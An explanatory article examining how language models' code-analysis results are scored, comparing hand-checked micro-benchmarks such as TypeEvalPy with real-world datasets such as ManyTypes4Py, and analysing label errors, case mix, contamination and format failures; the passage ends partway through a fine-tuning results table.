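# Hand-checked micro-benchmarks and real-world datasets as ground truth for language models on code analysis

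## How a model's analysis of code is marked right or wrong

Code analysis means working out facts about a program, such as what kind of value a variable holds, which functions call which, or whether an attacker could misuse the code. Programmers have long used static analysis tools for much of this work, which apply fixed rules to a program's text without running it. More recently, researchers have tried using large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for the same tasks. These models learn from large amounts of text and code and have no hand-written analysis rules.

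Evaluators score a model by comparing its answers with answers taken as correct, called the ground truth. The recorded answer for one test item is its label. A micro-benchmark is a set of very short programs, each written to test one language feature or one flaw, with labels checked by hand. A real-world dataset is a large collection of code from existing projects, with labels that its builders gathered automatically. The same model can score very differently on the two.

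### One program, three tasks

The Python program below is a shortened variant of one in *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Type and Call Graph Analysis* (Venkatesh, Sunil and colleagues, 2025), which tested 24 language models.

```python
1  def shout(text):
2      return text.upper()
3
4  action = shout
5  result = action("hello")
6
7  action = len
8  result = action("hello")
9  total = result + 1
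```

The name `action` first refers to `shout`, a function that turns text into capitals. From line 7 it refers to `len`, Python's built-in function for measuring length. So `result` is "HELLO" after line 5 and the number 5 after line 8.

Type inference is the task of working out what type of value each name holds when the programmer has not written it down. Python allows one name to hold different types at different moments, so the answer has to follow the assignments:

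| Item | Correct type |
|---|---|
| `text`, line 1 | `str` (text) |
| return value of `shout` | `str` |
| `action`, lines 4 and 7 | callable (a function) |
| `result`, line 5 | `str` |
| `result`, line 8 | `int` (whole number) |
| `total`, line 9 | `int` |

This is useful because some mistakes are type mistakes. If line 9 came right after line 5, the program would crash trying to add 1 to a piece of text. A tool with the correct types could warn about this before anyone ran the program.

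A call graph records which functions call which. Each arrow from a caller to the function it calls is an edge, and this program has three:

- main program → `shout`
- `shout` → `str.upper`
- main program → `len`

Lines 5 and 8 mention neither `shout` nor `len`, so getting the edges right means knowing what `action` refers to on each line.

Vulnerability detection is usually a yes-or-no question about whether code contains a flaw that an attacker could use. For the nine lines above, the answer is no. Adding a tenth line, `eval(input())`, changes the answer to yes if strangers can reach the prompt, because `eval` runs any text as Python code and `input` takes that text from whoever is typing. The same line is harmless on a programmer's own laptop, and nothing in the code shows which case applies.

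The other two tasks need conventions as well. An analysis that ignores the order of statements would give `result` a single label, "`str` or `int`", which is a legitimate answer to a slightly different question. The longer original program also ends by calling `eval` on a fixed string. The call graph that Venkatesh and colleagues describe as complete has no edge for `eval`. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Advances in Python Call-Graph Construction and Type Inference* (Venkatesh, 2026), includes that edge in its graph of the same program, plus a dashed edge from `eval` to the function it triggers. The program is a teaching example, not a test item, but the expert answer for its thirteen lines still changed between the two write-ups.

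### Where the correct answers come from

The most direct method is to have experts write the test programs and the answers together. Someone who writes a nine-line program to test one feature knows the answer before starting. *PyCG* (2021), by Salis and colleagues, presents a call-graph tool of the same name and 112 such programs. None has a condition or a loop, so each has only one path and its call graph is easy to work out. Two professional developers reviewed the set. One rated its completeness 6 out of 10, and the researchers then wrote more tests for features the reviewers had found missing.

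Checking by hand takes much longer on real code. *PyCG*'s first author also wrote out call graphs for five real packages, all under 3,500 lines, and needed about ten hours for each. When the team compared these graphs with the output of three tools, they found that the handmade graphs were missing 90 of 2,506 edges. That is a good result, under 4%, but this check can only find missing edges that at least one of the tools reported. *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023), by Huang and colleagues, likewise says that ground truth was "easy to build" for tiny programs but "a challenging task" for six real applications.

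For types, the annotations that developers write into their own code, such as `text: str`, provide ground truth without extra labelling work. *ManyTypes4Py* (Mir, Latoškinas and Gousios, 2021) searched for projects that depend on mypy, a widely used type checker, and collected 869,825 annotations from 5,382 of them. Only 12.2% of function arguments were annotated, and there is no reason to think these were a random sample. Annotation has spread since. *How do third party Python libraries use type annotations* (2026) found annotations in 83.39% of 11,021 libraries, though a library needed only one to count. It also found that developers sometimes remove annotations that cause errors.

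Python does not enforce annotations when a program runs, so a wrong one can sit in a project for years. It is harder to say how often this happens. *The Evolution of Type Annotations in Python* (2022), by Di Grazia and Pradel, is the usual reference. It covers 1.4 million annotation changes and reports that developers made 78.3% of commits (recorded changes to a project's code) despite type errors. This figure does not measure the share of annotations that are wrong, because a type error can come from faulty code as easily as from a faulty annotation, and one error can be enough to put a commit in that group.

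Vulnerability datasets mostly rely on fix commits, which are changes that repair a security flaw. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, give an example in C. A function reads a length from attacker-controlled data and copies that many bytes into a 64-byte buffer. The fix adds one line that rejects any length above that limit. A dataset builder can label the old version vulnerable and the new version safe with little more work than extracting the difference between them.

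Labels drawn from real fix commits are less reliable. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that automatic labelling marks as vulnerable every function that the commit changed, including functions that the developer edited only to keep them consistent with the repair, or where only the spacing changed. Functions that the commit did not change are marked safe, although they may still be vulnerable. Nong and colleagues put label accuracy, the share of labels that careful human checking confirms, below 60% in widely used collections.

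Labels can also come from another tool. According to *Typify* (2026), ManyTypes4Py started with developers' annotations and added more from the type checker Pyre. *LLMVul* (2026), a dataset of functions that programmers produced with AI assistants, labels a function vulnerable when two out of three static analysers flag it. This method needs almost nothing besides computer time. However, as Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, the labels inherit the tool's mistakes, especially false alarms. Voting removes some of these mistakes, but not the ones the tools have in common. When the labels are used to judge language models, a model also loses a point for correctly spotting something the tool missed.

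Finally, one can run the program and record what happens. Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel (2024) did this in *DyPyBench* for 50 Python projects with 681,000 lines of code. They had to find unlisted dependencies by hand and replace 51 test files that never finished, used too much memory or had other problems. The projects' own tests then took about an hour in total, but with every call recorded, they took an average of 215 minutes per project.

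A recorded call certainly happened, but a call may be missing from the records only because no test reached it, since the tests executed 82% of the lines. When Bouzenia and colleagues compared these records with the output of the PyCG tool, they found that PyCG had identified only 49% of the edges seen at run time. Part of this gap is a real omission, as methods of built-in types, such as `str.upper` in the example program, accounted for 59% of the called functions that PyCG missed. Another part comes from naming, since PyCG and the run-time records had written function names differently in roughly 12% of the mismatches.

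For security flaws, the equivalent is a working exploit, which proves that the flaw is reachable, at least in the environment where the exploit ran. Working exploits are scarce. Nong and colleagues mention one benchmark whose builders went through about 2,500 sources and 448 catalogued vulnerabilities and ended up with 23.

### From answers to a score

Suppose a model reports four edges for the example program: main → `shout`, `shout` → `str.upper`, main → `str.upper` and `shout` → `len`. Only the first two exist. Precision is the share of reported items that are correct, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of correct items that the model reported, here 2 out of 3, or 67%. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

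F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 57%

If the labelers leave out methods of built-in types, as the PyCG tool does, the ground truth shrinks to two edges, of which the model has found one. For the same answer, precision falls to 25%, recall to 50% and F1 to 33%.

Call-graph researchers often use a harsher rule that judges each test program as a whole. They call a graph complete if it contains no false edges and sound if it misses no true ones. These terms can be confusing, as Venkatesh and colleagues warn, because an "incomplete" graph in this sense has too many edges. The graph from the model above is neither complete nor sound, so the model gets no credit for its two correct edges.

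Type inference is usually scored by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the label. This works well for `int` but badly when two different answers are both reasonable. One developer may write `List` where another would write `Sequence`, a more general type that includes lists, and exact match gives zero if the model's answer is one and the label is the other. *TypyBench* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead scores two types by how many operations they share, which gives this pair 0.7. For call graphs, exact match can be less strict than it sounds. Venkatesh and colleagues' definition accepts a non-empty list of calls if every call in it appears in the label, so a model that named only `shout` as a call from the main program would get an exact match even though `len` is missing.

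A score also depends on the test set's coverage, which is the range of language features, types, flaws and program sizes it contains, and on its case mix, which is the proportion of each kind. In the collection by Mir and colleagues, ten types make up 50.56% of all annotations, with `str`, `int` and `bool` near the top. A model that got only those ten types right could score about 50% on a test with that mix while failing on more than 67,000 others. The problem is more extreme in vulnerability detection. If 3% of functions are vulnerable, a program that always prints "not vulnerable" is right 97% of the time, which is why Ding and colleagues reject plain accuracy as a measure. They also criticize F1 because it does not reflect how much false alarms matter when nearly all code is safe.

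Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers instead of analysing code. Nong and colleagues note that outsiders can seldom measure contamination directly, because many developers do not disclose their training data. Public projects are the obvious risk, because their files contain both the code and the developers' annotations. Dong and colleagues therefore divided their test projects by creation date to see whether models do better on older ones. Handwritten tests have an advantage while they are new, but lose it once someone publishes them with their answers.

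### The case for small programs and the case for real ones

Venkatesh and colleagues defend micro-benchmarks because each item isolates a feature, so a wrong answer shows what the model cannot handle. They also argue that people inspect the items by hand, whereas large-scale labels for real code are hard to obtain and "susceptible to human errors, which can skew the results". In a thesis, Venkatesh lists "Unverified Ground Truth" among the faults of current practice and objects that one overall score hides how a tool handles any particular construct.

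The point about isolating features seems clearly right. The point about human error is less well supported for types than it looks, because the 78.3% figure from the study cited for it does not measure wrong labels. It is much better supported for vulnerabilities, where people have rechecked samples of labels.

People who build datasets from real code argue that short artificial programs do not show how a model will perform outside the test. Chakraborty and colleagues wrote that a model trained on simple synthetic patterns will detect only those patterns, which "seldom occur in real life". They compared a textbook memory error of about ten lines with a real one from Linux networking software. The fix for the real error was tiny, but finding the error required reasoning about how several variables and functions fit together. *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2021),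 a literature review, cites seven studies that make similar complaints, one of which found that synthetic data can significantly inflate reported performance. Dong and colleagues object to testing types in isolated functions or files, since a type that looks fine in one function may conflict with how the rest of the project uses it. The same objection applies to much real-world testing, which often marks one annotation at a time.

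Each side acknowledges the other's main point. Venkatesh and colleagues list as a limitation of their study that micro-benchmarks may miss the complexity of real workloads, and Ding and colleagues call manual labelling reliable but labour-intensive. Two papers from 2025, *AVIATOR* and *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, present the choice as a trade-off between accurate labels and realistic code.

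Researchers disagree about whether a model that handles each feature separately also handles programs that mix them. A micro-benchmark alone cannot settle this, because it contains no such programs. A lower score on real code settles it only if the labels are good, since harder code and worse labels both lower scores. The question matters for choosing between tools as well as for interpreting scores. Nong and colleagues cite work in which artificial vulnerabilities were easier to detect than real ones and the ranking of detectors reversed from one test suite to another.

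## TypeEvalPy, a hand-checked test of type inference

TypeEvalPy is a micro-benchmark for type inference in Python, with 154 short programs and 860 labels. Ashwin Venkatesh and colleagues introduced it in *TypeEvalPy* (2023) to give researchers a standard way to compare tools. Venkatesh explains in the thesis that teams had previously tested their tools on different datasets.

The programs fall into 18 categories, which the team adapted from the PyCG call-graph tests. Classes have the most programs (26), followed by dictionaries (15) and imports (14), while exceptions have only two. Each label gives the type of a function's return value (239 labels), a function parameter (88) or a variable (533).

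### What the labels mean

The thesis explains the labelling rules with a program much like this one:

```python
1  def echo(arg):
2      x = arg
3      return x
4
5  result = echo("hello")
6  result = echo(1)
```

It has five labels:

| Item | Label |
|---|---|
| return value of `echo` | `int` or `str` |
| `arg`, line 1 | `int` or `str` |
| `x`, line 2 | `int` or `str` |
| `result`, line 5 | `str` |
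| `result`, line 6 | `int` |

The labels separate the two assignments to `result` but merge the two calls to `echo`. Labeling each call separately would be more precise, but most tools cannot produce answers in that form, so the team settled for merged labels.

TypeEvalPy simplifies the labels for containers, so no label contains a nested type. A list of whole numbers is labelled `List`, not `List[int]`, and its elements have their own labels where they appear in the program. This avoids arguments about how to write a complicated type, but it also removes something that models find hard. Dong and colleagues, who tested models on whole projects, list poor handling of complex nested types among the main weaknesses they found.

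The rule for parameters matters more when comparing tools. The label for `arg` lists the types that this program passes in, although `echo` would accept anything. Type checkers tend to report what a function accepts instead. Pyright, a checker that Microsoft maintains, generally reports `Any` for a parameter without an annotation, and it matched only 8 parameter labels when Venkatesh tested it. Jedi, a library that code editors use for completion, matched none. `Any` doesn't help a programmer much, but it fairly describes what `echo` accepts, and TypeEvalPy always counts it as wrong.

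Two members of the TypeEvalPy team checked the labels by inspecting the programs, using a debugger and reviewing the results one after the other, but they missed some errors. *Getting Python Types Right with RightTyper* (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2025) presents a tool that runs a program and records the types its values actually have. Testing the tool on TypeEvalPy revealed some wrong labels, and the TypeEvalPy team accepted the corrections. The paper does not report how many there were. This method can expose a wrong label only if the tool disagrees with it, so a few more may remain.

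### Twenty-four language models and two older tools

Venkatesh and colleagues used the suite to compare 24 language models with two existing tools, HeaderGen and HiTyper. HeaderGen is a static analyser that Venkatesh had helped to build, and HiTyper combines static rules with the predictions of a small neural network. Two of the language models came from OpenAI. The other 22 were open models from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, which the team ran on a single graphics processor with their weights compressed to four bits to save memory.

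At first the researchers asked each model to return its answers as JSON, a structured data format. The models often left out required fields or invented new ones, so the researchers switched to a numbered list of questions. Each question covered the type of one function, parameter or variable at a given line and column, and had a space for the answer. A script then extracted the numbered answers from each reply and converted them into the benchmark's format.

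A script generated the questions from the ground truth. For the `echo` program, a model would get five questions, one for each label, so it would not have to work out which items needed a type and could not lose marks by missing one or giving the wrong line number. HeaderGen received only the program and had to report the items and their positions itself. Venkatesh points out that in practical use an ordinary parser could produce the questions. That seems right, and finding the variables in a ten-line program is the easy part, so this help probably explains little of the gap between the models and HeaderGen. Still, the scores only measure how well a model infers the types of items already identified for it.

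These are some of the results, as numbers of exact matches:

| System | Return values (239) | Parameters (88) | Variables (533) | All (860) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 217 | 81 | 508 | 806 | 93.7% |
| mistral-large | 222 | 80 | 502 | 804 | 93.5% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 212 | 80 | 491 | 783 | 91.0% |
| codellama-13b | 193 | 77 | 458 | 728 | 84.7% |
| HeaderGen | 186 | 56 | 321 | 563 | 65.5% |
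| HiTyper | 163 | 27 | 177 | 367 | 42.7% |
| tinyllama | 42 | 7 | 53 | 102 | 11.9% |

Nineteen of the 24 models beat HeaderGen and one tied. For call graphs, by contrast, the same study found that static tools did better than every language model. HeaderGen's mistakes mostly come from constructs it has no rule for. When a program unpacks a list with a star, as in `a, *b, c = ...`, HeaderGen falls back on `Any`. It also misses decorators, which are functions that wrap other functions and can change what they return. It got 38% of the return values in the decorator programs right, against 86% for mistral-large.

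The figure for HeaderGen may be slightly too low. Its counts for all three kinds of item and its running time of 18.25 seconds are identical to those in an earlier paper by the same group, which used a version of the suite with 845 labels. If the team reused the old result, HeaderGen was not tested on the 15 newer labels. Getting all of them right would raise its score to 67%, which would not change the comparison.

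That earlier paper, *The Emergence of Large Language Models in Static Analysis* (Venkatesh, Sabu and colleagues, 2024), tested 26 models. GPT-4 did best, getting 775 of 845 labels right (91.7%). GPT-3.5 Turbo got 690 right, and 730 after the researchers trained it further on programs chosen to represent the test suites. Some of that gain may come from the model learning the style of the tests.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The thesis, from February 2026, still reports the same 24 models, and Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger also used GPT-4o. They removed labels for items that Python does not allow programmers to annotate, which left 827 labels. They scored the answers with a version of TypyBench's similarity measure, which gives partial credit for related types. GPT-4o scored 95% on the corrected suite. A newer model could add only about five points to that, so TypeEvalPy is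 no longer much use for telling strong models apart.

### Generating 7,121 programs from templates

Venkatesh and colleagues did not fully trust the high scores on their suite. Many of its labels are `str`, so a model that defaults to `str` could score well without analysing the program. Venkatesh adds that with so few programs, a good score might reflect memorised patterns. Writing thousands more by hand would have taken too long, so the team generated them.

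They began by turning existing programs into templates, replacing the concrete values with placeholders. A simple template looks like this:

```python
def first():
    return <value1>

def second():
    return <value2>

a = first()
b = second()
```

A configuration file lists the types that can fill the placeholders and the labels that follow from each choice. If the generator picks `int` for the first placeholder and `float` for the second, it inserts random values of those types, such as 7 and 2.5. It then labels `first` and `a` as `int`, and `second` and `b` as `float`.

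The generator works through every ordered selection of different types. With n types and r placeholders, the number of programs is

P(n, r) = n! / (n − r)!

With the four types `int`, `float`, `str` and `bool` and two placeholders, this gives 4! / 2! = 24 / 2 = 12 programs. (`int`, `float`) and (`float`, `int`) count as two programs. No type appears twice in a selection, so the two functions never both return `int`.

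The team then ran every program and threw away those that crashed, for example because they tried to add a string to a float. This can change which types remain. If a template adds its two values, six of the 12 versions crash, which removes every version containing `str`.

The result was 7,121 programs with 77,268 labels. The first author designed the initial templates, and the second author went through the generated programs and corrected errors. At ten seconds per label, checking them all would take about 215 hours, so the labels are probably only as accurate as the templates. Running the programs does little to check the labels, because a program with a wrong label can still run without errors. The generator also copies any mistake in a configuration file into every program it makes from that file. The thesis's example contains a small mistake, where the label for a line that assigns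 `b` gives the variable's name as `a`. The type is correct and this may be a slip in the write-up, but in a real configuration file the generator would have copied it 12 times.

The generated set is better as a check for contamination than as a check on understanding. TypeEvalPy's answers are public, and a model that had memorised `str` as the answer for a particular program would get it wrong once the value had changed to 7. But only the values differ between versions of a program, so the set is a weaker check on understanding, and its 77,268 labels provide much less evidence than that many independent ones would.

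### What changed, and the collapse of mixtral-8x7b

On the generated set, mistral-large overtook gpt-4o, getting 74,979 labels right (97.0%) to gpt-4o's 74,257 (96.1%). This is not surprising, since gpt-4o had led by only two labels on the original suite. More importantly, both models kept their high scores when the types changed, which is good evidence that they were not simply reciting answers or guessing `str`. HeaderGen's score barely changed, from 65.5% to 65.7%.

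Mixtral-8x7b, a mid-sized model from Mistral, fell from 79.8% on the original suite to 4.7%, and Microsoft's phi3.5-moe fell from 71.5% to 4.4%. Venkatesh suggests that both may have overfitted to strings, meaning that they did well on the original suite by favouring a type that was common there.

This explanation doesn't easily account for the size of the drop. In the template above, each placeholder is a `str` in three of the 12 programs, so a model that answered `str` to every question would get a quarter of the labels right. Mixtral-8x7b got only 377 of 58,374 variables right, or 0.6%. The filter for crashing programs removes some strings, but it would have to remove nearly all of them for a habit of answering `str` to produce a score that low.

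The model may instead have stopped following the answer format. If the script could not find the answers in the replies, scores would be near zero. The group had seen similar scores in its 2024 paper, where three versions of Meta's CodeLlama model scored zero out of 845, including the 13-billion-parameter version specialised for Python. The version of the same size trained to follow instructions scored 699. It is hard to believe that the Python version could not recognise a single string. Venkatesh and colleagues wrote in that paper that open models often strayed from the required format, and that their script for cleaning up the replies did not cover every case.

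The running times for mixtral-8x7b suggest the same thing. It slowed from 0.35 seconds per label on the original suite to 1.01 seconds on the generated set. Every other model the team ran on its own hardware became faster per label, including the larger mixtral-8x22b, which went from 0.78 to 0.30 seconds. A model that keeps writing after it should have stopped would slow down in this way. The 2024 paper describes this behavior in its call-graph tests, where some models ignored the instructions and kept producing irrelevant text until they ran out of time.

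Another hint is that the generated programs have about 11 labels each, compared with fewer than six in the original suite, so the models had to keep to the format for longer. A further hint is that mixtral-8x7b still got 18% of return values right on the generated set, but only 0.6% of variables. In the thesis's examples, the questions about functions come before most of those about variables, so a reply that began in the right format and then stopped following it would produce this kind of pattern.

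Phi3.5-moe shows the same split between return values and variables, but it was very slow on both sets, so we can learn little from its running time about what went wrong. None of this is proof, because the published tables count only correct answers, so a wrong type and an unreadable reply look the same. A count of the replies that the script could not read, or of how often each model answered `str`, would probably show which of these happened. Until then, the 4.7% is not a reliable measure of how well mixtral-8x7b infers types.

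### How much of the change comes from the case mix

The generator was meant to increase the variety of types, but it also changed the proportions of everything else. The number of programs a template produces depends on how many placeholders it has and how many types can fill them. With eight types, for example, a template with one placeholder produces eight programs, while one with three produces 336. The template shown earlier has two return values, two variables and no parameters, so each extra program generated from it lowers the overall share of parameters.

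This table shows the effect, together with gpt-4o's scores:

| Kind of item | Share of original labels | Share of generated labels | gpt-4o, original | gpt-4o, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return values | 27.8% | 23.3% | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Parameters | 10.2% | 1.2% | 92.0% | 82.3% |
| Variables | 62.0% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 97.2% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 96.1% |

Gpt-4o's overall score rose by 2.4 points even though it did almost ten points worse on parameters. The fall made little difference because the generated set has so few of them. To see what gpt-4o would have scored with the original proportions, one can multiply its score for each kind of item on the generated set by that kind's share of the original suite:

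0.278 × 93.4 + 0.102 × 82.3 + 0.620 × 97.2 = 94.6%

So the rise shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.9. Most of the apparent improvement came from more variables, on which gpt-4o is most accurate, and fewer parameters.

The same calculation gives mistral-large 95.2%, so its lead over gpt-4o shrinks from 0.9 points to 0.6. The whole lead comes from variables, where mistral-large got 834 more right. It did slightly worse than gpt-4o on return values and parameters.

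The effect is larger for mixtral-8x22b, one of three models the thesis lists as improving by more than five points. Its score rose from 87.9% to 95.1%, but with the original proportions it would have risen only to 91.3%, about half the improvement. On parameters alone, its score fell from 77% to 57%.

All 24 models and both older tools did worse on parameters in the generated set, which the overall scores don't show. It is not clear why. The generated values may make parameters harder, or the generator may have made more copies of the programs whose parameters were already difficult.

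Reweighting by these three kinds of item is only a rough correction, because the mix of language features changed even more. Programs about assignments account for 82 labels, or 9.5%, in the original suite and 33,673, or 43.6%, in the generated set. Programs about generators, which are functions that produce a series of values one at a time, went from 70 labels to 259, so their share fell from 8.1% to 0.3%. Mistral-large got 99.9% of the variables in the generated assignment programs right, but only 78% of the return values in the decorator programs, so the larger share of assignments favored it. The thesis breaks down the generated results for only three of the 18 categories, which is not enough to redo the calculation by language feature.

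If the generated set had the original mix of cases, HeaderGen would score 64.3% on it, still about 30 points behind the two best models. The mix matters much more for claims about smaller differences, such as which model improved or which of two close models is ahead.

### GPT-4o on TypeEvalPy and on real packages

Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger also tested GPT-4o on five popular Python packages: black, flask, httpx, pylint and rich. They removed the developers' type annotations, asked the model to fill them in again, and compared the results with the originals. They also deleted the written descriptions of functions, which might have given the types away. There were 10,964 annotations in all. Scores are on the same similarity measure as before:

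| Tool | TypeEvalPy | Real packages |
|---|---|---|
| RightTyper | 99.8% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 72.6% |
| pytype | 60.6% | 19.8% |
| MonkeyType | 32.9% | 57.5% |

RightTyper's score fell by almost exactly as much as GPT-4o's, which dropped 22 points, even though RightTyper watches the program run and does not have to reason about code. The difference between toy programs and real ones therefore may not fully explain GPT-4o's fall. RightTyper lost some points because part of the code never ran during the test, so it produced annotations for only about 93% of the items. Much of the rest of its loss came from developers choosing broader types than the ones that actually occurred, such as `Sequence` instead of `List`. TypeEvalPy's labels list the types that a program actually passes in, which are the types a tool like RightTyper records.

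The ranking of the weaker tools also changed. Pytype, a static analyser, scored well above MonkeyType on TypeEvalPy but far below it on the real packages. MonkeyType records types while a program runs but does not handle variables, and variables make up most of TypeEvalPy's labels.

Contamination may also have raised GPT-4o's score on the packages. The annotations were deleted from the prompt, but the model's training data may have included them.

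On TypeEvalPy, gpt-4o did best on variables, but Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger report that it did poorly on them in real packages. One of its common mistakes was to answer `None` where the developers had written an optional type. In a typical case from black, the variable `prev_type` starts out as `None` and is annotated `Optional[int]`, so it can hold either a whole number or `None`. For that line, `None` is incomplete by the developers' standard, but it would be correct under TypeEvalPy's rules, which label a variable with the type it holds at that point in the program.

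## ManyTypes4Py, type inference marked against developers' annotations

Researchers use ManyTypes4Py to train and test type inference tools. It is best known for its 869,825 developer-written annotations, but in version 0.7, released in August 2021, a type checker supplied most of the labels, which affects what a score on that version measures.

### Which labels developers wrote

Mir and colleagues downloaded the projects from GitHub in September 2020. They removed about 354,000 duplicate files, leaving 183,916, because a model tested on a copy of a training file could recall the answers. They then assigned 70% of the files to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing. They split the data by file rather than by project, so at least 3,327 of the 3,796 projects with test files also have files in the training set.

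Of the original annotations, 480,793 are on function arguments and 325,532 on return values. The remaining 63,500 or so, about 7% of the total, are on variables. Developers have less reason to annotate a variable, since the line that assigns it often makes its type obvious.

To get more variable labels, Mir, Latoškinas and colleagues (2021), in *Type4Py*, ran the type checker Pyre over the code and added the types it inferred. This worked only for variables, not for arguments or return values, and raised the total from 869,000 labels to 3.3 million. They also made a smaller, cleaned version by leaving out files that did not pass mypy, another type checker. It has about 1.2 million labels, 82% of them on variables.

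In version 0.7, the labels for arguments and return values come from developers, but most labels for variables come from Pyre, so a high score on variables mainly shows that a model agrees with Pyre.

Researchers still use the collection. *TypePro* (2026) tested its type-inference tool, which is based on language models, on 100 ManyTypes4Py projects. But public code tends to disappear over time. *Typify* could download only 500 of the 600 projects behind the older Typilus dataset. Version 0.7 of ManyTypes4Py does not contain the original Python files, so *ManyTypes4Py-Reconstructed* restored them.

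### The same two models on small programs and real code

In a master's thesis, *Assessing Large Language Models for Type Inference in python on real-world dataset*, Bharmal (2025) tested two 2024 models, Mistral's Codestral (22 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion parameters), on both TypeEvalPy and ManyTypes4Py.

Bharmal first compared two prompt formats on TypeEvalPy. One replaced every annotation with a blank for the model to fill in, and the other asked a numbered question about each item. Codestral scored 67.8% with blanks and 88.7% with questions, so Bharmal used questions for the real-world code.

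The real test set had 12,771 files. These are the exact-match scores before any fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task:

| Test set | Labels | Codestral | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeEvalPy | 860 | 88.7% | 83.6% |
| ManyTypes4Py, all labels | 93,575 | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| ManyTypes4Py, `Any` labels removed | 63,763 | 86.4% | 84.0% |
| ManyTypes4Py, built-in types only | 40,263 | 94.4% | 92.9% |

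Removing the `Any` labels raised Codestral's score by 25.6 points and Qwen2.5-Coder's by 23. Qwen2.5-Coder was slightly ahead with the labels included and Codestral was ahead without them, but the gap between the two models on real code was never more than 2.4 points.

Depending on the row, real code could seem much harder for Codestral than TypeEvalPy is, about as hard, or easier. Readers need to know what the filters removed to choose between these conclusions.

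### What the `Any` labels are

A type checker accepts every use of an item whose type is `Any`. Developers sometimes write `Any` on purpose, and type checkers use it when they cannot infer a type.

Bharmal describes the labels as written by developers and does not name a version of the dataset. But 72% of the labels in the thesis's test set are on local variables, compared with 7% or less in the original collection. This looks much more like version 0.7. Of the 29,812 `Any` labels, 29,119 are on local variables, where they make up 43% of all labels. Developers are unlikely to have written `Any` on that many variables. Most of these labels probably mark places where Pyre could not determine a type, so a model that inferred the correct type would be marked wrong.

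The published percentages are enough to estimate how often each model answered `Any` for these items. With the `Any` labels included, Codestral got 48.2% of 67,576 local variables right, or about 32,570. Without them, it got 81.7% of 38,457 right, or about 31,420. The difference is about 1,150, so Codestral matched roughly 4% of the `Any` labels on local variables. The same calculation gives 10% for Qwen2.5-Coder. (This assumes that the models gave the same answers to the remaining questions in both runs.)

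This explains the change in order. Across all kinds of item, Qwen2.5-Coder matched about 1,750 more `Any` labels than Codestral and about 1,580 fewer other labels. Its 0.2-point lead comes from answering `Any` more often, so it is little reason to prefer the model.

The filter matters much less when developers wrote all the labels. Wei, Durrett and Dillig (2023) tested their model, *TypeT5*, on part of ManyTypes4Py, using only developers' annotations. Their main measure leaves out `Any` and `None` labels and ignores some differences in how people write types. With these changes, TypeT5's score rose from 79.2% to 81.4% on common types and from 58.6% to 61.5% on rare ones.

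The filter that keeps only built-in types, such as `int` and `str`, differs in that it removes items that are hard for the model. Codestral got about 73% of the 23,500 excluded labels right, but 96% of those for the ten most common library types, such as `Path` and `DataFrame`. Most of its mistakes must therefore be on less common types, including classes defined within a project. Programmers may need the most help with these types, so the 94.4% is a poor guide to how useful the model would be.

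### Suspiciously high scores on developers' own labels

With the `Any` labels removed, Codestral got 94.3% of return types and 93.1% of parameter types right, compared with 87.9% and 92.0% on TypeEvalPy. The higher scores are surprising, since TypeEvalPy's programs are tiny and its labels avoid nested types. The Type4Py model, which Mir and colleagues trained on ManyTypes4Py itself, got only 56.4% of return types and 61.9% of parameter types right.

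The results on `Any` labels are even harder to explain, because the body of a function rarely shows that its author chose `Any` instead of a more specific type. The calculation above suggests that both models matched around nine in ten of the `Any` labels on return values and parameters, compared with 4% and 10% on local variables.

One explanation is that the developers' annotations were still in the code the models saw. Bharmal describes removing annotations for the prompts with blanks but mentions no such step for the questions about real files. If the annotations were there, the models could copy the answers for parameters and return values, but not for most local variables, because Pyre's labels were never in the source code.

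The models might also have memorised the files. Bharmal acknowledges that their training data may include some of the test projects, but argues that the task still requires an understanding of the code. This is unconvincing, because a model that has memorised an annotation doesn't need to infer it. Still, copying seems more likely than memorisation, since it would be surprising for a 7-billion-parameter model to memorise this many annotations from thousands of mostly obscure files.

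Deleting the annotations and repeating the test would show whether copying is the cause. Until someone does this, the scores on parameters and return values are weak evidence that the models can infer types. The scores on local variables are more informative, but they mostly measure agreement with Pyre.

### One file with 78 questions

The test file with the most questions is `forms.py`, from a web project, which defines forms for users to fill in. Its code follows a pattern like this:

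```python
class RegisterForm(Form):
    email = StringField("Email")
    password = PasswordField("Password")
```

Both models predicted `StringField` as the type of `email`, but the label is `Type[RegisterForm]`, meaning the class `RegisterForm` itself. Each model matched only one of the file's 78 labels before fine-tuning and all 78 afterward.

Bharmal calls the earlier answers "technically correct" but treats the labels as a broader classification that the models learned to recognise. This seems too generous, because `Type[RegisterForm]` describes a different object from a text field. A broader description would still be true of the field, as "number" is true of an integer. If a developer wrote `email: Type[RegisterForm]`, a type checker should report an error. The automatic labelling probably recorded the type of the surrounding class by mistake.

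The thesis reports a similar problem in `orm.py`, where both models matched 0 of 64 labels before fine-tuning and all 64 after. This file and the previous one are among the five with the most questions. Before fine-tuning, Codestral matched 57% of the labels across all five files, but 186 of 189 (98%) in the other three. Nearly all of its apparent errors on the five files are therefore in the two with doubtful labels.

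In another of the five, some labels are `Input`, while the models answered with a union of three named request types. `Input` is probably the project's name for that union. If so, the models' answers are equivalent to the labels, but exact match counts them as wrong.

### What fine-tuning taught the models

Bharmal fine-tuned both models on the training part of ManyTypes4Py. There was one training set with `Any` labels and one without, and the scores rose sharply:

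| Labels | Codestral before | Codestral after | Qwen2.5-Coder before | Qwen2.5-Coder after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.8% | 94.2% | 61.0% | 88.8% |
| `Any` removed | 86.4% | 96.9% | 84.0% | 93.8% |

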